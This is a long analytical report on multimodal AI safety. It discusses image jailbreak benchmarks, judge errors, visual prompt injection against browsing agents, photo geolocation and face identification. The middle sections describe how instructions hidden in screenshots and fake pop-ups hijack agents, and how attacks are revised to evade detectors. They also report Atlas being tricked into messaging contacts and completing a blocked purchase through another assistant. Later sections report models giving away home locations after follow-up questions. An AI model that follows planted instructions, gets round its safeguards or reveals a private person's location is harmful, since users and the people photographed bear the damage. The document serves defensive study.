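| Self-harm | 98.6 | 98.9 | 92.3 | 90.9 |
| Erotic content | 99.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 99.4 |

The August scores come from the lowest reasoning setting, where the model thinks least before answering. OpenAI chose this setting because it covers the vast majority of ChatGPT use. On self-harm, Luna gave a disallowed answer to about one prompt in eleven. The August version of Sol failed about seven times as often as the July version in this category, but both the model and the setting had changed. OpenAI found no significant difference between the August Sol and the model it replaced, which had scored 93.8% on self-harm. An earlier version of that model had scored 86.8%, so the everyday models had improved considerably over the preceding months.

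GPT-5.2 failed on roughly 1% of OpenAI's image prompts and on 8% of the ordinary prompts in the Fudan-led evaluation by Ma and colleagues. These figures could both be right, because the prompts and grading rules differ. OpenAI's grader applies OpenAI's own policies, while Qwen3Guard applies a general list of harms. OpenAI's four image categories also don't test whether the model helps with crimes such as fraud or making weapons. Its text tests have separate categories for violent and nonviolent illicit behaviour, and its image tests would benefit from the same categories.

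### One try or several

A safe rate normally describes a single attempt, but a user who gets a refusal can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If each try has a 10% chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance that five tries all fail is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so the user has about a 41% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. After ten tries, the chance is 65%. GPT-5.2 had a 97.24% safe rate under the image attacks, but even with a failure rate of 2.76%, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of success after 25 independent tries.

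Independence is a strong assumption. If the 10% arises because a model always answers one request in ten and never answers the other nine, the success rate stays at 10% however many times the user tries. Real models fall between this case and full independence, and some requests are evidently much harder to get answered than others. In the text test, GPT-5.2's answers were safe 54.26% of the time on average. If all 30 attempts on a request had been independent, the model would have defended practically none of the 100 requests, yet it defended six. This comparison is rough because the two measures used different judges.

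When $p$ is the average over many requests, the formula gives an upper limit for a user who resends the same request. A user who learns from each refusal may exceed that limit.

OpenAI accounts for repeated attempts in a separate jailbreak test. Automated attackers converse with the model and adapt their strategy as they go. When they are allowed $n$ attempts, the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. This is closer to what a determined user does than any of the fixed image sets. A version with images would be more informative than a more precise score on the existing image test.

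A drawback of counting repeated attempts, which OpenAI acknowledges in the August update, is that the grader also has to be right every time. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would, over 100 independent attempts, record at least one failure for 63% of requests even if every answer was harmless.

### Errors by the automated judge

Ma and colleagues had little choice but to automate the judging, because five models gave 13,000 answers each, too many for people to read. Their published examples of unsafe answers suggest that the judge is sometimes too strict. In one, given a suspicious email, GPT-5.2 explains that such messages rely on urgency, fear of loss and a trusted brand name, which is what banks tell their customers. In another, a model comments on a satirical picture about property deals in China. A few examples out of thousands can't establish an error rate, but these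 show how little it can take for an answer to be judged unsafe.

In a second odd result from the text test, Qwen3Guard classed 80.76% of GPT-5.2's answers as refusals but only 54.26% as safe, so it must have classed more than a quarter as both refusals and unsafe. Ma and colleagues explain that a model can begin by refusing and then supply the harmful content anyway, as happens in one of their image examples. But a quarter seems high for this pattern, and Qwen3Guard may have misclassified some of the answers.

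Qwen3Guard can also be too lenient when the harm depends on a picture, because it is a text model and rates the answer without access to the image. Advice to mix two products, for example, may be safe or dangerous depending on what the photo shows. This could partly explain the high scores on SIUO, where even Grok reached 87%. Ma and colleagues read those scores as a sign that models cope fairly well with harmless inputs that combine into something unsafe. The lower scores on MIS, which also depends on combining inputs, make that reading doubtful.

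A little arithmetic shows how much judge errors can matter. Let $u$ be the true share of unsafe answers, $f$ the share of safe answers that the judge wrongly flags, and $m$ the share of unsafe answers that it misses. The share it reports as unsafe is then

$$u_{\text{reported}} = u(1-m) + (1-u)f$$

If $f$ were 2% and $m$ were 20%, which are invented but plausible values, GPT-5.2's reported 2.76% under the image attacks would correspond to a true rate of about 1%, and Doubao's 41.32% to about 50%. Judge errors of this size would not change the ranking, but they would make it hard to say anything precise about the safest model. Similarly, a half-point change in OpenAI's scores of 98% and 99% could come from the grader.

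Alibaba's Qwen team made both Qwen3Guard and Qwen3-VL. If both models apply the same definition of harmful, Qwen3-VL's scores may make it look slightly safer than it is, though the results don't prove this.

A model that refuses everything would also get a perfect safe rate. Neither the Fudan-led image tests nor OpenAI's image-input test includes harmless requests as a check. This is a serious omission, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 often refused harmless questions when a blank image came with them. OpenAI notes in the GPT-6 Astra card that some of GPT-6 Luna's higher scores on its jailbreak tests may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

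### Old tests and missing safeguards

A test stops being useful for comparing models once they all score near the top, which researchers call saturation. OpenAI replaced its standard tests of disallowed text for this reason. The new tests use difficult conversations from real traffic, chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on them ranged from 70.8% for gore to 98.7% for nonviolent crime. OpenAI has not replaced the image test, which can still reveal weaknesses in the quick everyday models, as the self-harm scores show, but can hardly separate the flagship models.

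Results on a fixed set of attacks also depend on which models the attackers were targeting. OpenAI built a set of jailbreak prompts using attacker models that it had instructed to get past its earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused between 5.8% and 59% of these prompts, depending on the subject, and GPT-6 Astra refused between 91.5% and 98.3%. Astra is surely more robust, particularly as half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of the training. But the comparison favours Astra, because the attackers had targeted its predecessors. Despite its low refusal rates here, GPT-5.6 Sol scored at least 97.5% on the image-input test. That test uses plainly disallowed requests, and a model can handle nearly all of those and still fail against a well-made attack.

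OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers and other safeguards used in production. This helps show whether training has worked, but it overstates how often a ChatGPT user would get a harmful answer. Suppose a jailbreak works on the model 10% of the time and a classifier independently blocks nine in ten harmful answers. The user's chance of getting a harmful answer would fall from 10% to 1% per try, and from 41% to about 5% over five tries. Ma and colleagues' results are harder to interpret because they may include the effect of a provider's filters, and the consumer app may use different filters.

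None of these rates measures how often images lead to harmful answers in ordinary use, where most people aren't asking for anything harmful. OpenAI has a method for estimating how often a model will break its policies in ordinary use, but when it applied the method to GPT-5.6 Sol before release, it left out every conversation that contained anything other than text. It took a sample of real ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write the last reply again, and counted violations. It predicted, for example, that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy.

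## Instructions hidden in images that assistants read

In a prompt injection, unlike a visual jailbreak, the user is the victim. The danger is greatest with agents, which are models that click, type and download files on a user's behalf.

### From a planted message to an action

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the cheapest 55-inch television on a shopping site. An attacker who controls part of a page the agent will visit, perhaps an advert or a comment, puts a message there. The agent's software takes a screenshot of the page. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes computer-use agents, which receive only the screenshot and reply with coordinates to click, from browser-use agents, which also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. In both cases the screenshot contains the message, and the model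 can read it like any other text in an image.

The next step is the one that goes wrong. *SnapGuard* (2026), which proposes a detector for attacks in screenshots, describes an agent of the first kind as a function:

$$a_t = \pi(p, h_t, x_t)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt (the developer's standing instructions and the user's request), $h_t$ is the history of earlier screenshots and actions, $x_t$ is the current screenshot, and $a_t$ is the next action. The same model, $\pi$, processes both the user's request and the stranger's message. Only training leads it to treat the request, and not the message, as an instruction. If the model follows the message anyway, the software carries out the resulting action, often in accounts where the user is already logged in.

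An attack can fail at any point along this chain. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 600 trials of attacks using small altered patches in screenshots. The success rate fell from 84.5% on the paper's first measure to 20.3% when success meant a real effect on the computer.

### What an image adds

Prompt injection also works without images. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested 13 models on web pages containing planted instructions. When the models received the pages as plain text, they followed the instructions in 3.9% of cases. Some models warned about the planted instruction and followed it anyway.

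An image can hide instructions from both the user and a text-only filter. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues cite earlier demonstrations that used faint text in screenshots, tiny or low-contrast text in medical images, and text that becomes visible only after software shrinks the picture, as chat services routinely do.

A screenshot also leaves out where each button on a web page leads. The page's code records the address, but an agent that works from screenshots alone can't check it before clicking.

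This loss of information sometimes protects the agent. Attackers can also hide instructions in a page's code without changing how the page looks, and a model that sees only the screenshot never receives them.

### Tests on screenshots

In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. In eight of the 41 scenarios, the agents worked from screenshots, and the attack text was planted in places such as adverts and sidebars.

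Attacks succeeded in 3.13% of attempts in the screenshot scenarios, 4.82% in those where agents read text from tools such as email, and 2.51% in coding. The lower rate for screenshots does not show that they are safer than text tools, because the scenarios had different tasks and three models that could not take images count only towards the text figures. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse with screenshots, at 16.2% compared with 8.9% for text tools. Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model overall, had rates of 1.1% with screenshots and 0.6% with text tools. The attackers could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so real attackers would probably succeed less often per attempt.

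Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested harmless-looking pop-ups that imitated routine requests, such as signing in again. The button in each pop-up led to a download, a login form or a permission page under the attacker's control, and the button's destination address appeared only in the page's code. They combined six pop-ups, three outcomes and ten websites into 180 pages, and ran an agent based on Qwen3-VL-8B three times on each. With no defence, the agent completed the attacker's action in 92.0% of runs when it had only screenshots, and in 89.3% when it also had the list of page elements.

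The researchers then added defences and tested each one on the original pages and on pages that a language model had revised in up to ten rounds of feedback from that defence. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the attacker's action went through, first on the original pages and then on the revised ones.

| Defence | Screenshot only | Screenshot and page elements |
|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, a screenshot detector | 24.3 → 78.3 | 15.9 → 80.6 |
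| DeAction, which checks each action against the user's task | 60.9 → 88.3 | 70.4 → 74.1 |
| Examples of cautious reasoning in the prompt | 36.9 → 69.8 | 90.9 → 95.2 |
| WARD-2B, a model that looks for malicious content | 91.5 → 96.1 | 87.0 → 92.0 |
| A warning in the prompt, from the benchmark VPI-Bench | 96.5 → 99.1 | 89.4 → 96.7 |

SnapGuard's good early results were partly luck, because nearly all its alarms came from a check of the page's visual complexity, which was triggered by plain borders in many of the test screenshots. The warning in the prompt did not help. Several defences did stop nearly all of VPI-Bench's own pop-ups, which state the malicious task openly, so a high score on blatant attacks does not reliably predict performance on subtle ones.

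These rates probably overstate the danger to someone using a commercial assistant. The agent ran on a small open-weight model, the website behind each pop-up was a static picture, and the pop-up had only one button, which left the agent little else to click. A person might have clicked it too. However, the agent also typed something into the attacker's login form in 175 of 180 runs from screenshots alone, which is a clearer failure. The revised pages also worked on two other open-weight models without further changes, with average success rates between 84% and 95%.

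### What the GPT-6 Astra figures mean

OpenAI reports far lower failure rates for its flagship. It tests its models with GPT-Red, an internal model trained to invent prompt injections. Robustness to instructions planted in third-party content rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra. These figures are averages over all of GPT-Red's attempts, including attacks it later improved on.

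OpenAI does not say whether the test material included images. The GPT-5.6 system card describes the scenarios as similar to those of the Gray Swan competition, some of which used screenshots. But *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the paper on how OpenAI built the attacker, describes the competition's dataset as based on function calls, where a model requests data from a tool and usually gets text back. The 99.79% is therefore not a score for images, and Astra's robustness to planted images could be higher or lower.

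At a failure rate of 0.21%, 100,000 attacks reaching the model would produce about 210 failures, compared with 3,770 at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate. That is an 18-fold improvement, but 210 successful attacks could still be worthwhile for a criminal who can plant messages cheaply. The number of ordinary page visits would be much larger than the number of attacks. If one page in a thousand were hostile, which is an invented figure, it would take 100 million visits to encounter 100,000 attacks.

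Real failures would also cluster, because an attacker who finds a message that works can put it on many pages, and every agent running the same model may then fail in the same way. In the Gray Swan competition, near-copies of one template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. It is hard to tell from the average rate how much damage one good attack could do before the developer notices it.

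A separate Gray Swan test of Astra did include computer use, along with coding and text tools. It used 1,810 selected attacks from competitions in early 2026 and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario. The estimate was 8.5% for a version of Astra with safeguards enabled and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fifteen independent attempts at 0.21% each would give about 3%, so the selected attacks were probably harder to resist than GPT-Red's average attempt. OpenAI gives no separate figure for the computer-use scenarios, though that figure would be the most useful for judging the risk from screenshots.

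### Training the model to ignore planted instructions

OpenAI trained GPT-Red against models that were learning to resist it. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defending models earned theirs for ignoring the attack and finishing the user's task. Without the requirement to finish the task, a model could learn to be safe by abandoning any task that looked suspicious. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6 and scaled up the approach for Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the attacker found a working injection against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

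In some of this training, Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red an image generator and let it change a fixed region of a screenshot, such as a banner advert, or add or replace a picture among retrieved documents. A replacement had to preserve the facts needed for the user's task. They write that GPT-Red has so far had less training on tasks with images, and that they plan to expand that training. Models trained against GPT-Red have therefore probably had less training on planted images than on planted text.

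The training also aims to separate data from instructions. OpenAI ranks the parts of a model's input by source. System and developer instructions come first, then the user's, then material returned by tools. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranking source. A screenshot normally comes from a tool, so any text in it should have the lowest rank, however official it looks. A scanned letter that the user uploads is a harder case, because a stranger wrote it but it arrives with the user's message. The model can also get the ranking wrong, because it learned the ranking in training and the software doesn't enforce it.

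### Detectors and their false alarms

A provider can instead put a separate detector in front of the agent. *WAInjectBench* (2025) collected 2,022 malicious and 948 harmless images to test such detectors. According to Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, the detectors did well on some attacks that used explicit instructions or visible alterations, but poorly on attacks without explicit instructions or with changes too small to see.

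They also retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages. The retrained version stopped every attack in their test, but it flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups when given only the screenshot and 76.7% when also given page text. The original version flagged 1.1% in both cases. On harmless pop-ups adapted from VPI-Bench, the retrained version flagged 45.6% and 42.1%, respectively. It seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general, which would make it very annoying to use on the real web. The test also appears to use the original attack pages rather than ones revised to evade the retrained detector.

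### Permissions and confirmation

Limits on what an agent may do work the same way for images and text, because they don't require anyone to recognise the attack. For example, an agent that has no way to send email can't leak data by email, even if an image tells it to. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) recommends giving agents only the tools a task needs, having ordinary software check every action against the user's permissions, and requiring human approval for payments, data exports and deletions.

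OpenAI also gives its models a confirmation policy, which consists of instructions on when to stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase. In simulated office work with ambiguous instructions, this policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. It did not reduce Astra's rate of data leaks, which was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. These tests measure carelessness more than resistance to planted instructions. A model misled by an attacker might also not ask the user, so a check in ordinary software is a stronger safeguard than an instruction to the model.

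A demonstration in August 2026 showed both the value and the limits of such checks. According to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*, researchers from the security firm Zenity used hidden instructions on a web page, apparently ordinary text, to make OpenAI's Atlas browser message every contact in a WhatsApp account. In a separate experiment, OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing an Amazon purchase, but the purchase went through when the researchers had Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant to complete it. Zenity had reported its findings to OpenAI in January, and OpenAI said it had since strengthened the browser's protections.

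### Which defences free users receive

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card describes the confirmation policy as part of ChatGPT, and its Astra card describes it as the default for users, but neither specifies a plan. Training against attacks is part of the model itself, so free users benefit from it whenever the free tier runs a model trained this way.

Smaller models are not necessarily easier to hijack. TechRepublic reports that GPT-Red's planted instructions succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against the mid-sized Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the smallest of the three. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, however, small models followed planted instructions most often, at 4.2% compared with 0.6% for closed-source models. Training may matter more than size. Planted instructions can also do less harm to free users whose assistant can't send, buy or delete anything, though they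 could still distort the summary of a document the user uploads.

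## Finding where a photo was taken and who is in it

A correct answer about where a stranger's photo was taken can do harm without a jailbreak or a planted instruction. The person who posted the photo may never have meant to reveal where they live. Safety classifiers may not catch such requests. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, tried Meta's classifier Llama Guard 4 on location requests, and it consistently labelled them safe. (Doxing means publishing someone's private details, such as a home address, against their will.)

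### How a model infers a location

Without GPS data, a model can infer a photo's location only from the scene. Vegetation, climate and terrain suggest a part of the world. Architecture and road markings narrow it down, and a sign or an unusual piece of street furniture may identify the street.

In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) looked at which clues Google's Gemini 3 Flash mentioned in its reasoning when it got a location right. For photos it placed within 1 km, it mentioned signs in 69% of cases, small pieces of street infrastructure in 66%, architecture in 56% and road features in 55%. For photos it placed only roughly, the most common clues were the type of environment (80%), plants (75%) and climate (75%).

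A model can work out where a photo was taken by combining clues that aren't distinctive on their own. In one example, the model read the names of three chain businesses on a shopping street. It concluded that the street was in the United States, then in Texas, then in a particular district of Austin where all three have branches. It also described the view as being from an upper floor of a nearby apartment building. Suppose that a country has 5,000 shopping districts and that each of three chains has a branch in 2% of them. Any one chain narrows the search to 100 districts. If the chains chose their sites independently, the expected number of districts with all three by coincidence would be 5,000 × 0.02³, or 0.04, so a district that has all three is almost certainly the right one. Real chains cluster in the same wealthy areas, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

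Changing a photo is a better test of which clues a model used than reading its written reasoning, which does not prove what produced the answer. OpenAI's o3 named a church in Suzhou, China, from a photo, but could name only the city after Luo and colleagues covered a steel cross in the photo. In other photos, enough clues remained for o3 to succeed anyway. In photos of people outside their homes, the clues it used most were street layout and front garden design, which few people would think to hide.

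### Measured accuracy

The first version of the study by Luo and colleagues attracted attention for reporting that ChatGPT running o3 placed 60% of images within a mile of where they were taken and 84% within five miles. The 50 street-level images came from Google Maps and showed people, with blurred faces, outside private homes in the United States. The sample was small, and the researchers tried several prompts on each image and kept the most precise answer. If that meant the answer closest to the true location, an attacker could not do the same without already knowing the location.

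Their later version, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, is a much better test. The researchers built this benchmark, DoxBench, from 500 photos they took in California with their own phones. They counted a single guess as correct if it fell within 564 metres, the radius that California's privacy law uses to define a precise location. Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct on 19.7% of the photos, GPT-5 on 17.4% and o3 on 14.7%. People without special training, recruited online, were correct on 6.0%.

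Some models scored low mainly because they rarely gave a usable location. GPT-4o gave one for only 13% of the photos, but half of those guesses were within about 400 metres. Simply rewording the prompt produced a usable location for 74% of the photos on which it had given none, so its low score of 6.0% reflected a tendency to withhold locations more than an inability to find them.

Shi and colleagues collected 525 outdoor photos from around the world and removed famous landmarks and anything else that directly gave away the location. Gemini 3 Flash, given web search and a prompt that made it list its clues before narrowing down the area, placed 25.71% of the photos within 1 km of the correct location and 58.48% within 25 km. Half the guesses were within 9.2 km, but the average error was 521 km because a few guesses were on the wrong continent. The researchers put the cost at 17.3 cents a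 photo, although their total of $95.38 works out at about 18 cents.

The newest figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). Anthropic tested models on 6,000 photos from the photo-sharing site Flickr, without tools or web search. Claude Mythos Preview placed 23.7% of the photos within 1 km of where they were taken, compared with 18.0% for Claude Opus 5, 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 16.7% for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The models might have seen some of these photos in training, since many have been online for years, but Anthropic found a similar pattern with photos from after the models' training data ended.

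Anthropic says its best models are approaching superhuman ability at locating photos. The median error was 37 km for Mythos Preview and 151 km for the top 0.01% of players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess locations from street-level images. But the players saw different images, and they could turn and move around. Researchers at Georgia Tech (2026) made a fairer comparison with a benchmark called GeoRC, which uses the same images for players and models. Three expert players each located 500 images and wrote down their reasons, which gave the team 800 explanations to compare with those of models such as GPT-5. Alan Ritter, one of the researchers, disputes OpenAI's early position that GPT-4V could do little more than recognise a city or a famous monument. Even if OpenAI was right about GPT-4V, the models of 2026 can do much more.

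### Why the figures differ

The table compares the main results with those of a further study, by Yang and colleagues, which also measured accuracy.

| Test | Photos | Model | What counted as correct | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, first version | 50 street-level images of people outside homes | o3 | Within 1.6 km, best of several prompts | 60% |
| Luo and colleagues, later version | 500 phone photos from California | o3 | Within 564 m, one guess | 14.7% |
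| Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* | 1,200 photos with people or other sensitive content | GPT-5 | Within 1 km, with the model free to decline | 28.7% |
| Shi and colleagues | 525 ordinary outdoor photos | Gemini 3 Flash | Within 1 km, with web search | 25.7% |
| Anthropic | 6,000 Flickr photos | Mythos Preview | Within 1 km, no tools | 23.7% |

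The o3 model has both the highest and the lowest score here. The first test used a radius of one mile, which covers about eight times the area of the second test's 564-metre radius, so its scoring was far looser. The photos and prompts also changed between the two versions, and it is impossible to say how much of the drop each change explains.

Prompting alone can greatly improve a model's ability to locate a photo. When Shi and colleagues simply asked GPT-5-mini where their 525 photos were taken, it placed 7.6% within 1 km of the correct location. Web search raised this to 11.1%, and their structured prompt raised it to 17.0%. A low score from a single plain question is therefore weak evidence of what a persistent user could learn.

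Accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of photos. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, tested 25 models on four collections of images. The models did poorly on generic street views but reached 61% accuracy on images resembling social media posts. People tend to photograph and share places that stand out, which are easier for the models to locate.

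These percentages don't measure the chance that a stranger can find a particular person. Someone who posts fifty photos from the same neighbourhood gives an attacker fifty opportunities, and a caption or a known home town removes much of the uncertainty. But in a dense city, an estimate within 1 km of the right place may still leave thousands of possible homes.

### What a model should reveal

A provider could ban the model from ever giving a location, or from giving anything more exact than a city. Yang and colleagues argue for a different standard, based on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's privacy theory of contextual integrity. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. A patient, for example, expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist but not to an employer. For a photo, this depends on whether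 the person who posted it, and the people in it, could reasonably expect a stranger to learn the location.

To test models against this standard, the researchers selected 1,200 photos from public collections, most of them showing people. Human annotators answered seven questions about each photo, including how recognisable the place was, whether the photographer had meant to show it, and whether a face was visible. In the last question, they chose whether a model should reveal nothing, the country or city, or the exact location. The team then asked 14 models where each photo was taken and compared the level of detail in their answers with the level the annotators had chosen.

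The best score was 49.7%, by o3. The table gives the results for four models, in percent. The last two rows are estimates for hypothetical models that treat every photo alike, calculated from the results of models that gave an exact location almost every time.

| Model | Right level of detail | Too much | Too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 49.7 | 38.9 | 11.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.3 | 11.5 | 39.2 |
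| GPT-4.1-mini | 48.5 | 29.5 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5 | 45.3 | 47.6 | 7.1 |
| Always declines | about 40 | 0 | about 60 |
| Always gives the exact location | about 39 | about 61 | 0 |

The best models are thus only about ten points better than a model that doesn't use the photo. Their ranking is also not very meaningful. In three repeat runs, o3 averaged 44.4% and GPT-4.1-mini 50.2%, while GPT-5 revealed too much in 51.6% of cases.

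The accuracy score also counts every mistake equally, although some are more serious than others. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 have almost the same score, but o3 mostly reveals too much and Claude mostly too little. When the annotators thought a model should decline, o3 gave a more specific answer 72% of the time, GPT-5 83.5% and Claude 20.4%. Claude's mistakes are clearly preferable, because a user loses very little by not getting the name of a monument, whereas a stranger who gets a home address may do serious harm.

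The models can apply these norms to some extent. When Yang and colleagues turned the task into multiple-choice questions and supplied the annotators' rules, GPT-5 chose the right level of detail 64.7% of the time. Showing it three similar photos with the annotators' decisions also reduced its over-disclosure. It seems to apply the norms much less reliably when it answers a question without this help.

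Ordinary follow-up questions led o3 to give exact locations more often. The researchers asked for the country and then for the specific place. On photos whose takers had apparently not meant to show the location, o3 gave an exact one in 97.2% of cases, up from 34.7% after a single question. When the researchers instead used an obvious jailbreak, which told the model to ignore all rules and complete a list in a second image, o3's rate fell to 16.8%. GPT-5 gave an exact location in more than 90% of cases with either method.

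GPT-5 probably reveals too much less often in everyday use than in these results, because the researchers deliberately chose sensitive photos. The annotators also followed rules that the researchers had written, partly from privacy laws, so "human judgment" here means one considered set of norms, not public opinion. The prompt may have both encouraged and discouraged disclosure. It described the model as an expert in locating images, but it also asked for whatever level of detail was appropriate to disclose, which few real users would do.

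### A landmark, a protest and a home

One of the example photos shows the replica of the Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas. Under contextual integrity, a model can give the exact location, because someone who photographs a landmark usually wants people to see where they are. A blanket ban on locating photos would withhold the location, and so would a model that declines whenever a person is in the frame. The ban protects nobody here, and the user could easily find the location elsewhere.

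Another example is a photo of a political protest outside Ukraine's parliament in Kyiv. Under the researchers' rules, as under a blanket ban, a model should decline to give the location. Their reason is that an exact location could help someone identify the participants, and attendance can reveal political opinions. But anyone who knows Kyiv will recognise the building, so refusing does little to protect these protesters. It would do more to protect people at a small meeting on an ordinary street.

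The protest example also shows a weakness in applying Nissenbaum's theory to chatbots. The theory considers who receives the information, and a newspaper checking a photo is a different recipient from a police force compiling a list, but the model usually can't tell them apart. Yang and colleagues therefore treat the recipient as an unknown third party who might be malicious. This is sensible, but it replaces the theory's focus on relationships with a rule about what is in the picture.

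Under both approaches, the model should not give the address of a private home. A ban that still allows the model to name the city is too weak for someone hiding from a violent former partner, because knowing the city may be enough to put them in danger. Contextual integrity is better in principle because it can require the model to give no location at all. But it depends on the model recognizing that the photo shows a home and continuing to decline when the user asks again, which o3 and GPT-5 did not do reliably.

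For now, it seems best to always refuse requests about homes and children and to judge the rest by context. The fixed rule would be only a small inconvenience to honest users, because people who live in a house already know its address. It would also be easier to test than a model's judgment.

### Journalists and regulators

Journalists have good reason to locate other people's photos, including photos of protests, because they need to know whether a picture of an explosion or a crowd comes from the place in the caption. Eliot Higgins of the investigative group Bellingcat said in April 2025 that models had improved dramatically at locating photos since 2023 (quoted in Willison, 2025). He compared the change to replacing a hand whisk with an electric one, and added that someone still has to check the result.

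Bellingcat's own tests support that advice. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, a republished Bellingcat article, describes a 2025 trial with 20 of the group's holiday photos, with each answer scored from 0 to 10. Google's AI Mode, a search feature, did best and was the only one to recognise a beach in the Dutch town of Noordwijk. GPT-5 did worse than OpenAI's older o4-mini-high and placed the same beach in France. Most of the models made up an answer at some point. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* describes a separate test of seven chatbots on ten images by photojournalists, in which the tools often got protests, conflicts and natural disasters wrong. Both tests are small and the models are now old, but confident wrong answers are still a danger. A journalist can check an answer against a map before publishing, but a stalker who trusts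 it may go to the wrong person's home.

The campaign group Privacy International accepts that journalism and robotics may benefit from inferring where photos were taken, but concentrates on the risks. Its *Nowhere to Hide?*, part of a project funded by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists immediate risks including covert surveillance, doxing, discriminatory policing and profiling. It adds that people may speak and assemble less freely if any photo can reveal where they were, and that social media companies could make money from locations they infer. The group wants regulators to harmonise how they assess, reduce and govern these risks, because accountability is currently unclear.

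The case for some regulation is strong because the people most at risk are often not the provider's customers and have no contract to rely on. Common rules would also keep a careful provider from losing users to a careless one. Rules for hosted services could slow casual misuse, but they would not stop someone from running Kimi K3 on their own hardware. In Anthropic's test, Kimi K3 placed more photos within 1 km of their true location than Claude Sonnet 5 did.

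### Editing a photo before sharing it

People can also protect a photo by blurring or removing revealing details before they post it, but this works only moderately well. When Shi and colleagues removed such details from their 525 photos, the share that GPT-5-mini located to within 1 km fell from 17.0% to 10.9%. The remaining clues still pointed to the true location.

GeoShift plants false clues in a photo to mislead models about where it was taken. A model first identifies the features that would be hard to change, such as climate, terrain and vegetation. It then picks a false location that shares them and chooses a few small details to alter, and an image editor makes the changes. In a photo of a ship in San Diego, GeoShift altered the ship's name and some lettering, replaced the American flag with an Australian one and added a faint watermark. The model used to locate the photo then gave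 Sydney as the answer.

When Gemini 3 Flash planned the edits, using about three per photo, the share of photos the same model located within 1 km fell from 25.71% to 3.81%. Its median error rose from 9 km to 1,156 km. Protecting a photo cost about 6 cents and took 36 seconds. When the attacking model could make three guesses, at least one was within 1 km for 9.0% of the photos. In roughly two-thirds of the cases where protection failed, the model had detected contradictions between the clues. In the rest, the photo contained something too distinctive for small edits to disguise.

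These results are impressive, but the method has drawbacks. It produces a false picture, which would mislead a journalist as easily as a stalker, and many people would not want a false flag in a holiday photo. Both tested versions used Google's online image editor, so users had to send the original photo to a company to keep its location private. Someone who posts several photos of the same place would need matching edits in all of them. An edit that works now can also fail later as models improve.

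### Naming the people in a photo

Knowing where a photo was taken and who is in it can help a stranger find that person. Someone who photographs a passenger on a train and learns her name can often find her employer, her relatives and sometimes her address. She can't object because she isn't part of the conversation with the model. A wrong name can be just as harmful, because people may then suspect or harass somebody who was never there. These are good reasons for the restrictions on identifying private people, which providers also include in their usage policies.

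A face-search engine measures a face and looks for a match in a database of labelled photos. A chat model has no such database, but it can connect a face with a name if the two appeared together often enough in its training data, which is likely for a film star and unlikely for a private person. Even if it refuses to recognise faces, it can still help identify someone by reading a name badge, recognising a school uniform or, in some services, searching the web.

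OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse these requests and, in its 2023 system card, reported a 98% refusal rate in tests with photos of celebrities, politicians and its own employees. More recent evidence is similar but less systematic. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks a model to identify the real person in a photo and provide personal information about them. The model declined and offered to discuss the picture's context instead. It also guessed which fictional character the person was dressed as, which is a reasonable way to help as long as the user doesn't take the guess as fact.

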